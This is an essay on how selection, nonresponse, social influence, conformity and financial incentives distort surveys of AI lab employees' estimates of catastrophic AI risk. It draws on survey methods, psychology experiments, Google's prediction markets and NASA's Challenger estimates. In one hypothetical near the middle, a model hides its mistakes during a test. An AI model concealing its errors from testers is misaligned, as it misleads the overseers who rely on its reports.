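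Many worried people, including Hubinger, stay. An employee with a high estimate may think that a less careful person would take over the job, or may be waiting for shares to pay out. Unworried people probably leave too, but nobody reports it. An engineer who decides that AI is overhyped and goes back to a university has no reason to write an open letter about it. If enough people like that leave, departures raise the lab's average estimate.

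Some people who leave one AI lab join another. Coxon and Schulman, for instance, both left OpenAI and went on to work at other AI companies. Moves like these change each lab's average without changing the industry's. If someone who puts the risk at 15% leaves a lab that averages 20% for one that averages 10%, both averages go up. A journalist comparing the two labs before and after the move could wrongly conclude that employees at both had become more worried.

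### Who answers

People who are worried about AI may be more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers probably are more likely to respond, since a handful of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. It also knows of a few researchers who refused to take part because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents.

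Industry researchers' answers would be among the most useful here, but they are also among the hardest to get. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed people in AI safety and ethics, also underrepresented industry researchers relative to their influence.

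This may not have changed the AI Impacts results much, because most of the traits that Grace and colleagues could look up showed no significant link to people's views on machine intelligence. But a public profile can show where somebody works without showing how worried they are. The pattern could matter more in a lab. If Marks is right that senior staff are more concerned, and if they are too busy for surveys, the average will be too low.

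The best way to find out what non-respondents think is to get some of them to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". Worried that other sceptics had also declined, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a philosophy conference and 17 from the list of most cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two highly cited researchers expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average and median. The philosophy participant expected it earlier than their group's average but later than its median.

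Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics were missing, and rightly added that the sample was too small for confidence. The evidence is even weaker for catastrophic risk, because they reported the comparison only for dates, not for the chance of catastrophe. The 25 people who ignored a personal plea to respond are also surely more like Dreyfus than the three who answered are.

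People who volunteer a forecast may differ even more from their colleagues than people who answer a questionnaire. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Kaj Sotala's behalf, illustrates this with a 1973 poll by the AI pioneer Donald Michie. In that poll, 46 of the 63 experts counted thought adult-level AI was at least 50 years away, whereas the most common answer in Armstrong and Sotala's collection of published predictions was 15 to 25 years. This is a single data point, as the post notes, but it suggests that a lab's beliefs might look different if we heard from every employee and not just those who post.

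### What a survey team can do about it

The team should start with a complete staff list as its sampling frame. Only the company has this list, so outsiders need its cooperation. With the list, the team can draw names at random, calculate the true response rate and follow up with people who don't reply. A random sample of 300 employees, of whom 240 answer after repeated reminders, would be far more informative than 1,000 volunteers. AI Impacts has tested some ways to raise the response rate and stop people's opinions from affecting whether they reply. It paid people $50, sent at least four reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". A vague description would work less well inside a company, because the first respondents would tell their colleagues what the questions were.

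Weighting corrects for groups that answer at different rates. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the worried AGI conference participants made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered, because 65% of them replied, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The average chance of an existential catastrophe across the four groups is about 17% if each group is weighted by how many people answered, close to the published 18%, and about 12% if each is weighted by how many were invited.

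A lab could weight by team and by length of service in the same way, but this works only if the people who answer resemble the teammates who don't. In the worked example, suppose the 100 worried employees are the whole safety team and the 500 calm ones work elsewhere. Weighting by team then recovers the true average of 5.0%. If every team has the same mix of worried and calm people, weighting by team changes nothing and the estimate stays at 8.75%. Real labs will be somewhere in between. Team labels can also be misleading. Goldman reports that after OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, some of the staff moved to other teams and continued similar projects. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites earlier work showing that conventional weighting can even make the bias worse.

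In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed a more ambitious correction, which aims to estimate how the decision to answer is related to the answer itself. It requires something that changes people's willingness to reply without changing their beliefs, and a randomly assigned payment is ideal. Suppose a lab offers $50 to a random half of its staff. Among those not offered the money, 20% reply and their average p(doom) is 10.5%. Among those offered it, 40% reply and the average is 9%. The additional people who reply when offered money are less worried, so the staff who still don't reply are probably even less worried.

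Heckman's method quantifies this by assuming that beliefs and willingness to answer follow a joint bell curve. The average among respondents is m + kλ, where m is the average for all staff, k measures how strongly worry and willingness to answer are related, and λ depends only on the response rate. λ is about 1.40 when 20% reply, 0.97 when 40% reply and zero when everyone does. Solving 10.5 = m + 1.40k and 9 = m + 0.97k gives k ≈ 3.5 and m ≈ 5.7%.

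The bell curve is the weak point, because nobody can check its shape among people who never answer. Actual p(doom) answers don't look like a bell curve, since they pile up on round numbers near zero and trail off towards 100%. If the unpaid group had averaged 12% in this example, the formula would have implied that the people who never replied hold an average p(doom) of about minus 2%. If you instead assume that those people are just like the ones whom the payment brought in, who must have averaged 7.5%, the estimate for all staff is 8.1%.

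Dominitz and Manski prefer to assume nothing about the people who don't answer. They use bounds that Charles Manski worked out in 1989. Suppose 40% of a lab's staff answer, and 45% of those give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those respondents make up 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of all staff. If none of the 60% who didn't answer would give at least a 10% chance, the share among all staff is 18%. If all of them would, it is 18% + 60% = 78%. The true share is therefore between 18% and 78%, provided that people answered honestly.

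The width of that range always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so a bigger sample doesn't narrow it. With 400 answers, the usual margin of sampling error would be about 5 points either way, but that margin leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% replied, and 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share of everyone invited who hold that view could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 91%.

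It's fair to object that such bounds are far too cautious. Dominitz and Manski discuss a 2024 election poll that reached under 2% of the voters it tried. Its worst-case range would cover almost everything, yet election polls usually miss by only a few points. But pollsters can adjust their weights after each election, when they see how wrong they were, and surveys about p(doom) have no such result to check against. A better answer to the objection is to add assumptions openly and show how much each one narrows the range. If we assume that between 20% and 60% of the staff who didn't answer would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the range shrinks from 18–78% to 30–54%. Readers who find that assumption too strong can substitute their own.

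These remedies deal only with who answers. Learning what people who left or never joined believe requires asking them. In the worked example, adding the 100 leavers back would raise the average from 5.0% to 7.1%. Including people who turned down an offer would bring it nearer to 11%, but the average would still leave out everyone who never applied. A lab's recruiters know who received offers, but someone who refused a job because the company frightens them may not want to fill in its questionnaire. Leavers' inside knowledge goes out of date, so it would be best to ask them in their last week, using the same wording as the staff survey.

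A lab could also ask new employees the question before their first day and again every year. Comparing each person's answers over time would separate the effect of hiring from the effect of working there. If most people at a lab say 5%, nobody can tell without those first answers whether they already thought so when they were hired or changed their minds after they arrived.

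## How do colleagues change what an employee believes and says?

Suppose a new employee puts the risk at 5% on her first day and at 15% a year later. She may have learned something at the lab, for instance that a model had hidden its mistakes during a test. She may have noticed that colleagues she respects say 15% and adopted their number. Or she may still think 5% but say 15% because a low figure would sound naive in her team. In another team, she might feel pressure to give a lower figure than she believes.

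Only learning from evidence adds to what the group knows. When people copy one another's conclusions, a survey counts one person's judgement several times. When they say what they don't believe, the survey doesn't record their beliefs at all. An employee could answer 15% in any of these cases, so the survey team can only find out which one occurred by varying how and when it asks.

### Copying a conclusion

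Sensible, honest people can reach a wrong answer by copying each other. In an information cascade, which economists modelled in the early 1990s, people ignore their own evidence because the opinions they have already heard outweigh it. In a simple example, employees take turns saying whether a new model is safe or dangerous, and it is in fact dangerous. Each employee starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely, and has private evidence that points to the correct one 70% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

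1. The first employee's evidence happens to be misleading, so she says "safe".
2. The second employee's evidence is misleading too, and he also says "safe". The chance of two misleading results in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.
3. The third employee's evidence points to danger. But she can work out that both colleagues found evidence of safety, and two findings outweigh one. She now thinks the model is 70% likely to be safe, and says "safe".
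4. The fourth employee realises that the third would have said "safe" whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and says "safe", as does everyone after him.

If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next person is in the same position as the first, assuming that people trust their own evidence when the odds are even. The group therefore agrees on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many people join in. If a hundred employees had pooled their evidence instead, most of it would have been misleading less than once in 10,000 times.

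If the employees had stated probabilities instead of verdicts, the first three would have put the chance of safety at 70%, 84% and 70%, and the fourth could have told from the drop that the third had found something worrying. Inferring colleagues' evidence this way is harder in a real lab, where opinions don't arrive in a clear order. An employee who hears 15% from three colleagues can't tell whether they found three separate problems or all read the same essay.

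### Agreeing in public

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for him, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. The students gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials (Franzen and Mader 2023, *The power of social influence*).

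Asch also let some students answer in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi et al., 2018) reports that people followed the group on 43% of trials when they answered publicly and on 12.5% when they answered privately. Control groups that faced no pressure made errors on 1% of trials. So about 30 of the 42 percentage points added by group pressure disappeared when people answered privately. The remaining 11 or 12 points suggest that some students had come to doubt what they saw.

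The private figure may be too low, because the student was the only one answering privately and may have felt like an outsider, and so been more willing to disagree. In another experiment that Sowden and colleagues cite, the rates were 58% in public and 33% in private. It's also easy to exaggerate how much people conform. In Asch's experiments, 75% of participants gave in at least once, but 95% defied the group at least once, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

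Lab employees can't check p(doom) by looking, so their situation is closer to judging a political question than to judging the length of a line. Franzen and Mader tested both kinds of judgment in Bern with 210 participants. When people heard others' opinions on political questions before giving their own, the conformity rate was 38%, compared with 33% for the lines. Paying people for correct answers about the lines lowered the rate to 25%. But in an earlier experiment with 90 people, which Franzen and Mader describe, a $20 prize for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a hard one. People who badly want to get a hard question right have good reason to look at what others say, so caring about the truth may not protect lab staff from copying.

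An anonymous survey should remove much of the pressure to agree in public. In a 1955 experiment by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, participants conformed less when their answers were anonymous, though they still conformed. If Coxon is right that senior staff admit to more fear in private than in the press, they should give higher estimates of risk anonymously than they do publicly. But anonymity can't undo the influence colleagues have already had on what employees believe.

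The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, shows how hard it is to tell these influences apart. In it, 89 people gave a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment before and after a talk by Nate Soares, MIRI's president and one of the study's two authors. Soares argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, and a moderator put counterarguments to him. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The authors acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure after such a talk, which anonymous polling reduces but does not eliminate.

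Among the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Newcomers may have moved more because they had the most to learn from the arguments or because they had the most reason to defer to the speaker.

### When people compare estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see one another's estimates but have no reason to please anyone. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for good estimates. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing,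 depending on the question.

When the students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. An outsider who saw a dozen people converge on an answer would have been wrong to trust it more for that reason.

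The students' individual estimates did become more accurate, however, as a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed. Individuals can improve without improving their average, because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a jar holds 16 sweets and two people guess 10 and 30. Their average is 20, which has a squared error of 16. The individual squared errors average 116 and the variance is 100, and 116 − 100 = 16. If they share their guesses and move to 18 and 22, both are closer to the truth and the individual squared errors now average 20. But the variance has dropped to 4, so the squared error of the average is still 16.

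Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the group's average could improve too. They recruited 1,360 people online, had 320 answer alone and placed the rest in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Between rounds, people in the networks saw the average estimate of those they were connected to. In 13 networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other 13 one person had far more than anyone else.

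In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10%, because people who were further from the truth tended to revise their estimates more, which moved the average towards the better-informed. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* describes the same pattern among clinicians. In the unequal networks, the group followed the person at the centre. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away from it.

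The disagreement with the Zurich study is probably partly due to its size, as Becker and colleagues' simulations suggest that it was too small to detect an improvement like theirs. The distribution of the first estimates also matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls the centralisation of the network the key property. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich study and Becker and colleagues' experiment, and found that no network structure is best for every question. When a few people guess far too high, the plain average is poor to begin with and giving some individuals extra influence tends to improve it, but when the guesses are more evenly spread, extra influence tends to make the average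 worse.

A median stops a few extreme answers from dominating, so the long upper tail in answers about p(doom) is a weak argument for letting a chief executive set the tone. The bigger doubt is whether the lab employees who resist changing their estimates are the ones who know more. An employee may keep her estimate because she has read an incident report that she can't discuss, or because she has been defending the same number online for years. Influence within labs is also far from equal, since the chief executive's essays reach everyone and a junior engineer's doubts reach a few people at lunch. Even with equal influence, a group's average may not improve. In a later experiment by Becker on financial forecasts, groups converged on their original average.

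### Misjudging what colleagues think

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most members think, so people can conform to a majority view that doesn't exist. If most of a lab's staff privately put the risk of catastrophe at 20% but believe their colleagues put it at 5%, they may all talk as if it were 5% and so confirm one another's mistake.

The best evidence from a neighbouring field is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated what share of the field would agree. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible.

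| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field should give more priority to insights from related disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

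Only 11% of respondents correctly guessed that more than 80% would want more insights from other disciplines. Researchers seem to have overestimated how common one opinion on scaling was because its supporters were vocal. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's scientific standards may be less willing to speak up, which would explain why others underestimate their number. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

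Some of these gaps may be exaggerated. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50%, which looks like a large error whenever the true figure is near 0% or 100%. Because the survey lacked answers from 95% of the field, some guesses may also have been closer to the field's real opinion than the survey results were. Both problems would be smaller in a lab that got most of its staff to answer.

In the same survey, 36% of respondents thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A lab could ask its staff for their own p(doom) and for their guess at their colleagues' median answer. The guess is useful because the lab can check it as soon as the survey closes. If staff put their own p(doom) at 20% but guess that the median is 5%, managers will know that office conversations are a poor guide to what people think. Publishing the result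 would correct the mistake, but it would also give everyone a number to copy in the next survey.

### How many independent opinions does a lab have?

Colleagues' errors tend to be correlated. At Google, for example, employees who sat near one another made correlated trades in the company's internal prediction markets. An average of colleagues' beliefs therefore contains less information than it would if their errors were independent.

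Suppose n people give estimates whose errors have the same variance, σ², and the same correlation, r, between any two people. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². The first term comes from the individual errors and the second from the pairs. Taking the average divides this by n², which gives σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m people with independent errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

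m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r = 0.3, a thousand employees provide as much information as about 3.3 independent people (1,000 / 300.7). The value of m can't exceed 1/r, however many employees the lab surveys.

| People asked | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

So it's better to ask a few people at each of several labs than many people at one. If r is 0.3 within each lab and errors at different labs are independent, ten people from each of four labs are worth about 10.8 independent people, over three times as much as a thousand from a single lab. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because staff at all the labs read much of the same research and some move between them.

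Nobody knows r for p(doom), because measuring it would require knowing the errors. Nobody can estimate it from the survey answers alone either, because a mistake that everyone shares shifts all the answers by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. For the same reason, the usual margin of error would be too small. A lab could estimate r from its employees' forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark results, but employees might share more of their errors about extinction, because they get no feedback on those forecasts.

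### Private answers, reasons, then private answers again

Keeping employees from talking to one another would reduce r, but would also stop them learning from one another's evidence. The Delphi method is designed to let people learn from one another without the pressure to agree. Everyone first writes down a probability and their reasons in private. An organiser circulates the reasons without names, usually with a summary of the answers, and everyone then answers again in private. Some versions repeat the cycle.

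Private first answers prevent a cascade because nobody has yet heard a colleague's answer to follow. Exchanging reasons then lets an employee who found something worrying tell the others what it was. The second answer is private too, so people can change their minds, or refuse to, without anyone watching.

The experiments in Zurich and online tested much of this procedure but left out the reasons, and their results were mixed. Reasons seem to matter. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that written feedback gave no improvement over independent estimates, whereas discussion made estimates significantly more accurate. But their groups were very small and did the task several times, while the independent participants did it once, so practice may explain some of the gain. Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that small groups that discussed a question produced better estimates than large crowds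 of independent people, and that giving explicit arguments was an important part of the discussion.

These studies give stronger evidence for exchanging arguments than for doing so in writing. Almaatouq and colleagues treat open discussion as a form of centralised influence, because talkative or persuasive people can dominate it, and the Delphi method as relatively decentralised. Discussion can therefore work better than Delphi on some questions and worse on others. In a lab, where the dominant speaker may be somebody's manager, written reasons seem safer. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so they can't show that exchanging arguments improves judgements about extinction.

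A lab could test how much its employees copy each other's estimates. After employees first answer privately, it could show a random half of them their colleagues' reasons, show the other half the same reasons along with their colleagues' numbers, and then ask everyone again. If the second group's answers bunched together much more tightly, seeing the numbers would be the cause. The lab should keep both rounds of answers in any case, because it can't collect independent estimates from employees once they have seen what their colleagues think.

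## How do pay, shares and legal exposure change the answers?

Even when an employee answers privately, before hearing anyone else's number, her pay, her shares in the company and legal risk can distort her answer. She may talk herself into believing a lower figure than the evidence supports, which is motivated reasoning, or knowingly report a figure she doesn't believe, which is strategic reporting.

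Suppose an employee has seen evidence that would lead an impartial person to put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. She would like her work to be safe, and she sincerely believes the risk is 8%. When a journalist asks, she says 3%. An anonymous survey could recover the 8%, because she would no longer have to worry about who hears her answer, but it couldn't recover the 15%, because she doesn't believe it.

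People can be biased in this way without noticing. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that randomly assigned people to be plaintiffs or defendants in a legal dispute and gave them material about the case to read. Each side's idea of a fair settlement favoured its own interest, which made agreement harder. The bias came from selective evaluation of the evidence, and people who learned their role only after reading the material were less biased. Babcock and Loewenstein also found biased judgements of fairness in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

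Roles were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the two sides differed much from the start. A safety researcher and a sales manager could likewise honestly draw different conclusions from the same incident report because of their jobs. But what counts as a fair settlement is partly a matter of opinion, so these experiments don't show how much a job would shift someone's estimate of a physical danger.

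### Mortgage managers and their own homes

After the US housing crash of 2007–2009, many people assumed that Wall Street had seen it coming and kept selling mortgage investments anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what mid-level managers did with their own money. A manager who privately expected a crash might still tell clients that house prices would keep rising, but she would have no reason to buy herself a second home at the top of the market.

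The study compared 400 managers who worked in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages into tradable investments, with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. Most of the managers were picked at random from the 2006 attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference. Public records showed which homes all 1,200 people had bought and sold.

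The managers were no quicker than the others to sell before the crash. In 2005 they bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 times for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. Measured against keeping their original homes, the managers' buying and selling over the decade also did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers at firms that issued mortgage investments did about 6 points worse than those at firms that bought them, even though the issuers should have been the most likely to know what was wrong with the loans.

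This evidence has gaps. The managers may have bet against housing in ways that don't appear in property records. They also weren't subprime borrowers, so we can infer little from their homes about what they thought of the riskiest loans. Some staff called the investments garbage in e-mails that later surfaced in lawsuits, so people could know that a product was bad and still not expect the whole market to fall. Cheng and colleagues also can't say why the managers were wrong. Their bonuses may have made them hopeful, or perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available.

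Even so, these managers would probably have given honest, reassuring answers to an anonymous survey in 2005. That should worry anyone who hopes anonymity will reveal what insiders "really know."

Researchers can't repeat this test at an AI lab, because extinction would make every investment worthless. An employee who puts the risk at 50% has no more reason to swap her shares for bonds than one who puts it at 1%. She might save less for retirement, but so might a colleague who expects AI to make everyone rich.

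### Optimism inside Google

Forecasts that employees make about their own company are easier to check. In 2005 Google opened an internal prediction market, where staff used play money to trade claims that paid out if a given event happened, such as a project finishing on time. The price of a claim can be read as a probability. Traders competed for prizes totaling $10,000 a quarter, or roughly $25 to $100 per active trader.

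Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed two and a half years of trades by 1,463 people. Prices were fairly accurate overall, but outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. In two-outcome markets, the good outcome traded at an average of 46% but happened about 20% of the time. Google's share price more than tripled over the period, so this wasn't an unlucky time for the company.

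Two details suggest that mood and loyalty were part of the cause. The bias appeared only in markets on things that employees largely controlled, such as product quality and office openings, and not in those on customer demand or outside news. The overpricing was also 4.4 points larger after a day on which Google's shares did 2% better, although one good day on the stock market has almost no bearing on whether a project will meet its deadline.

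New recruits were the most optimistic, and the bias shrank as traders gained experience. But these traders found out every quarter whether they had been right, so experience may not reduce bias in the same way among people who forecast extinction.

In the same data, neighbours at Google made correlated trades. An employee was 12% to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away had done so. Trades by people on different floors of one building were no more alike than trades by people in different cities. Google moved its staff between desks about every 90 days, so Cowgill and colleagues could check whether the company was seating like-minded people together. Employees' trades matched those of their current and recent neighbours but hardly matched those of people who would sit near them three months later, so sitting together probably caused the agreement. If a lab's incentives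 make a few people optimistic, their optimism can therefore spread to colleagues who own no shares.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) added data from the carmaker Ford and the materials firm Koch Industries, and looked more closely at who was optimistic. At Google, members of a project's team and their friends tended to bet on its success. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but mostly had no stake in the project, were less optimistic and traded better. This analysis reuses much of the Google data, so it doesn't independently confirm the first.

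It also can't show whether traders bet on what they believed or bet strategically. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that staff might have pushed prices up to impress managers, who could see the prices on the company's internal home page. But traders bet so heavily against one hiring goal that a senior executive joked to the whole company about the shocking "lack of brown-nosing".

For a lab, the obvious lesson is to ask experienced people outside the team being judged. But optimism could move p(doom) in either direction. Suppose the true chance that a lab builds superhuman AI within ten years is 50%, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is 20%, making the overall risk from that lab 10%. An employee who is 10 points too optimistic about the research, but right about safety, would put the overall risk at 12% (60% × 20%). One who is right about the research but 10 points too optimistic about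 safety would put it at 5% (50% × 10%).

| What the employee is too optimistic about | Chance of building it | Chance of catastrophe if built | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Research progress only | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Safety only | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Both | 60% | 10% | 6% |

Pride in the company's research raises an employee's estimate of catastrophic risk, and faith in its safety work lowers it. The final figure alone doesn't show the size of each effect, so a survey should ask separately how capable the employee expects the company's AI to become and how likely its safety work is to fail.

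### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

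He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a risk more than 30 times lower than engineers at Marshall did, so the usual story of honest engineers and deluded managers doesn't fully explain the estimates. Rocketdyne's staff had a product to defend, while the independent adviser, who had the least to defend, gave the highest estimate. Differences in incentives fit this pattern at least as well as differences in rank, but four figures, some from informal interviews, can't settle which explanation is right.

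Feynman couldn't decide whether the managers were deceiving others or themselves. They may have wanted to reassure the government so that it kept funding them, or they may have believed their figure because they hardly talked to their own engineers. There was certainly some self-deception about the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, officials said there was "a safety factor of three". But the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. A lab that counts each contained incident as proof that its safeguards work would be making a similar mistake.

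If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority at AI labs, the pattern there is the reverse of NASA's. One possible reason is that senior people at a lab are often researchers who still follow the technical work closely, so they may be more like NASA's engineers than its managers. They may also be rich enough to speak freely. Another possible reason is that a high estimate of failure threatened NASA's budget because the agency was selling reliability, while AI labs sell powerful systems, and a warning that these are dangerously powerful doesn't obviously put customers off.

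### Shares, contracts and courts

The sums at stake are far larger than Google's raffle prizes. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. These listings could bring many employees the most money they ever make.

One anonymous answer can't move a share price, so shares give employees little reason to lie in an anonymous survey. But shares do give them a reason to want the risk to be low, and anonymity doesn't remove that bias. Shares can also keep employees from speaking publicly, particularly when they have to stay in the job to receive them. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares, and that he had nothing left to gain from raising its valuation.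 That makes it more credible that he believes his own warning, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. It doesn't make the warning more accurate, because people can also give up money for a mistaken belief.

Contracts can silence people after they leave, too. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024 with about $2 million at stake, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). OpenAI dropped the practice that May after press reports caused an outcry, and released former employees from the promise unless it had been mutual. Silence from people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they were content, since they may have signed.

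California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers, but it is much less suited to protecting those who share their beliefs about risk. Developers of frontier AI may not punish or gag employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety. The report has to go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. An engineer who tells a newspaper that she puts the chance of extinction at 20% is not reporting a specific danger to any of these, and if she works on products, the law may not cover her.

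Employees also have to consider that their estimates could be used in court. The mortgage traders who called their products garbage presumably didn't expect a judge to read what they wrote. A lab employee who types "30%" into a company chat creates a record that lawyers for an injured customer or an angry shareholder might later obtain. A staff survey creates a similar problem for the company. If the average estimate were 20% and the company had told investors that the risk was remote, the survey could be used against it. Its lawyers might reasonably advise against running the survey, or ask for vague wording.

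Formal risk disclosures won't reliably show what employees believe. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI will describe the possible end of civilisation in the companies' share offerings. Companies have a legal reason to list anything that might go wrong, since investors find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. A prospectus that warns of catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that anyone at the company fears one.

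### Reasons to overstate the risk

Some incentives push estimates up. A high number gets attention, and a researcher known for warning about AI may find it hard to announce that she has become less worried. Safety teams compete with other teams for staff and computing power, and a larger danger strengthens their case. As in the bargaining experiments, none of this requires dishonesty. The gap between safety researchers and industry staff in Field's survey could come from who chose each job or what the job taught them, but some of it may come from what each group would like to be true.

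The more common accusation is that the warnings are advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are in effect saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry, thinks the labs' talk of slowing down is marketing meant to address public hostility to AI before the labs sell their shares.

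The financial part of this charge has some basis. Most analysts interviewed for Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) were unmoved by the September warnings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought a dangerous technology might even be good for sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some of his peers feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the companies and dilute other shareholders. An employee who wanted to raise the share price would therefore have trouble knowing whether to put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

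Alexander gives the fullest reply, pointing out that researchers with no shares in the labs are worried too. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, both began warning the public in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Alexander also shows that some leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, Dario Amodei was already debating how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity.

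This is good evidence against the idea that the labs invented the danger to sell their products, since the warnings began years before the labs existed. People with AI to sell don't reliably warn about it, either. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical".

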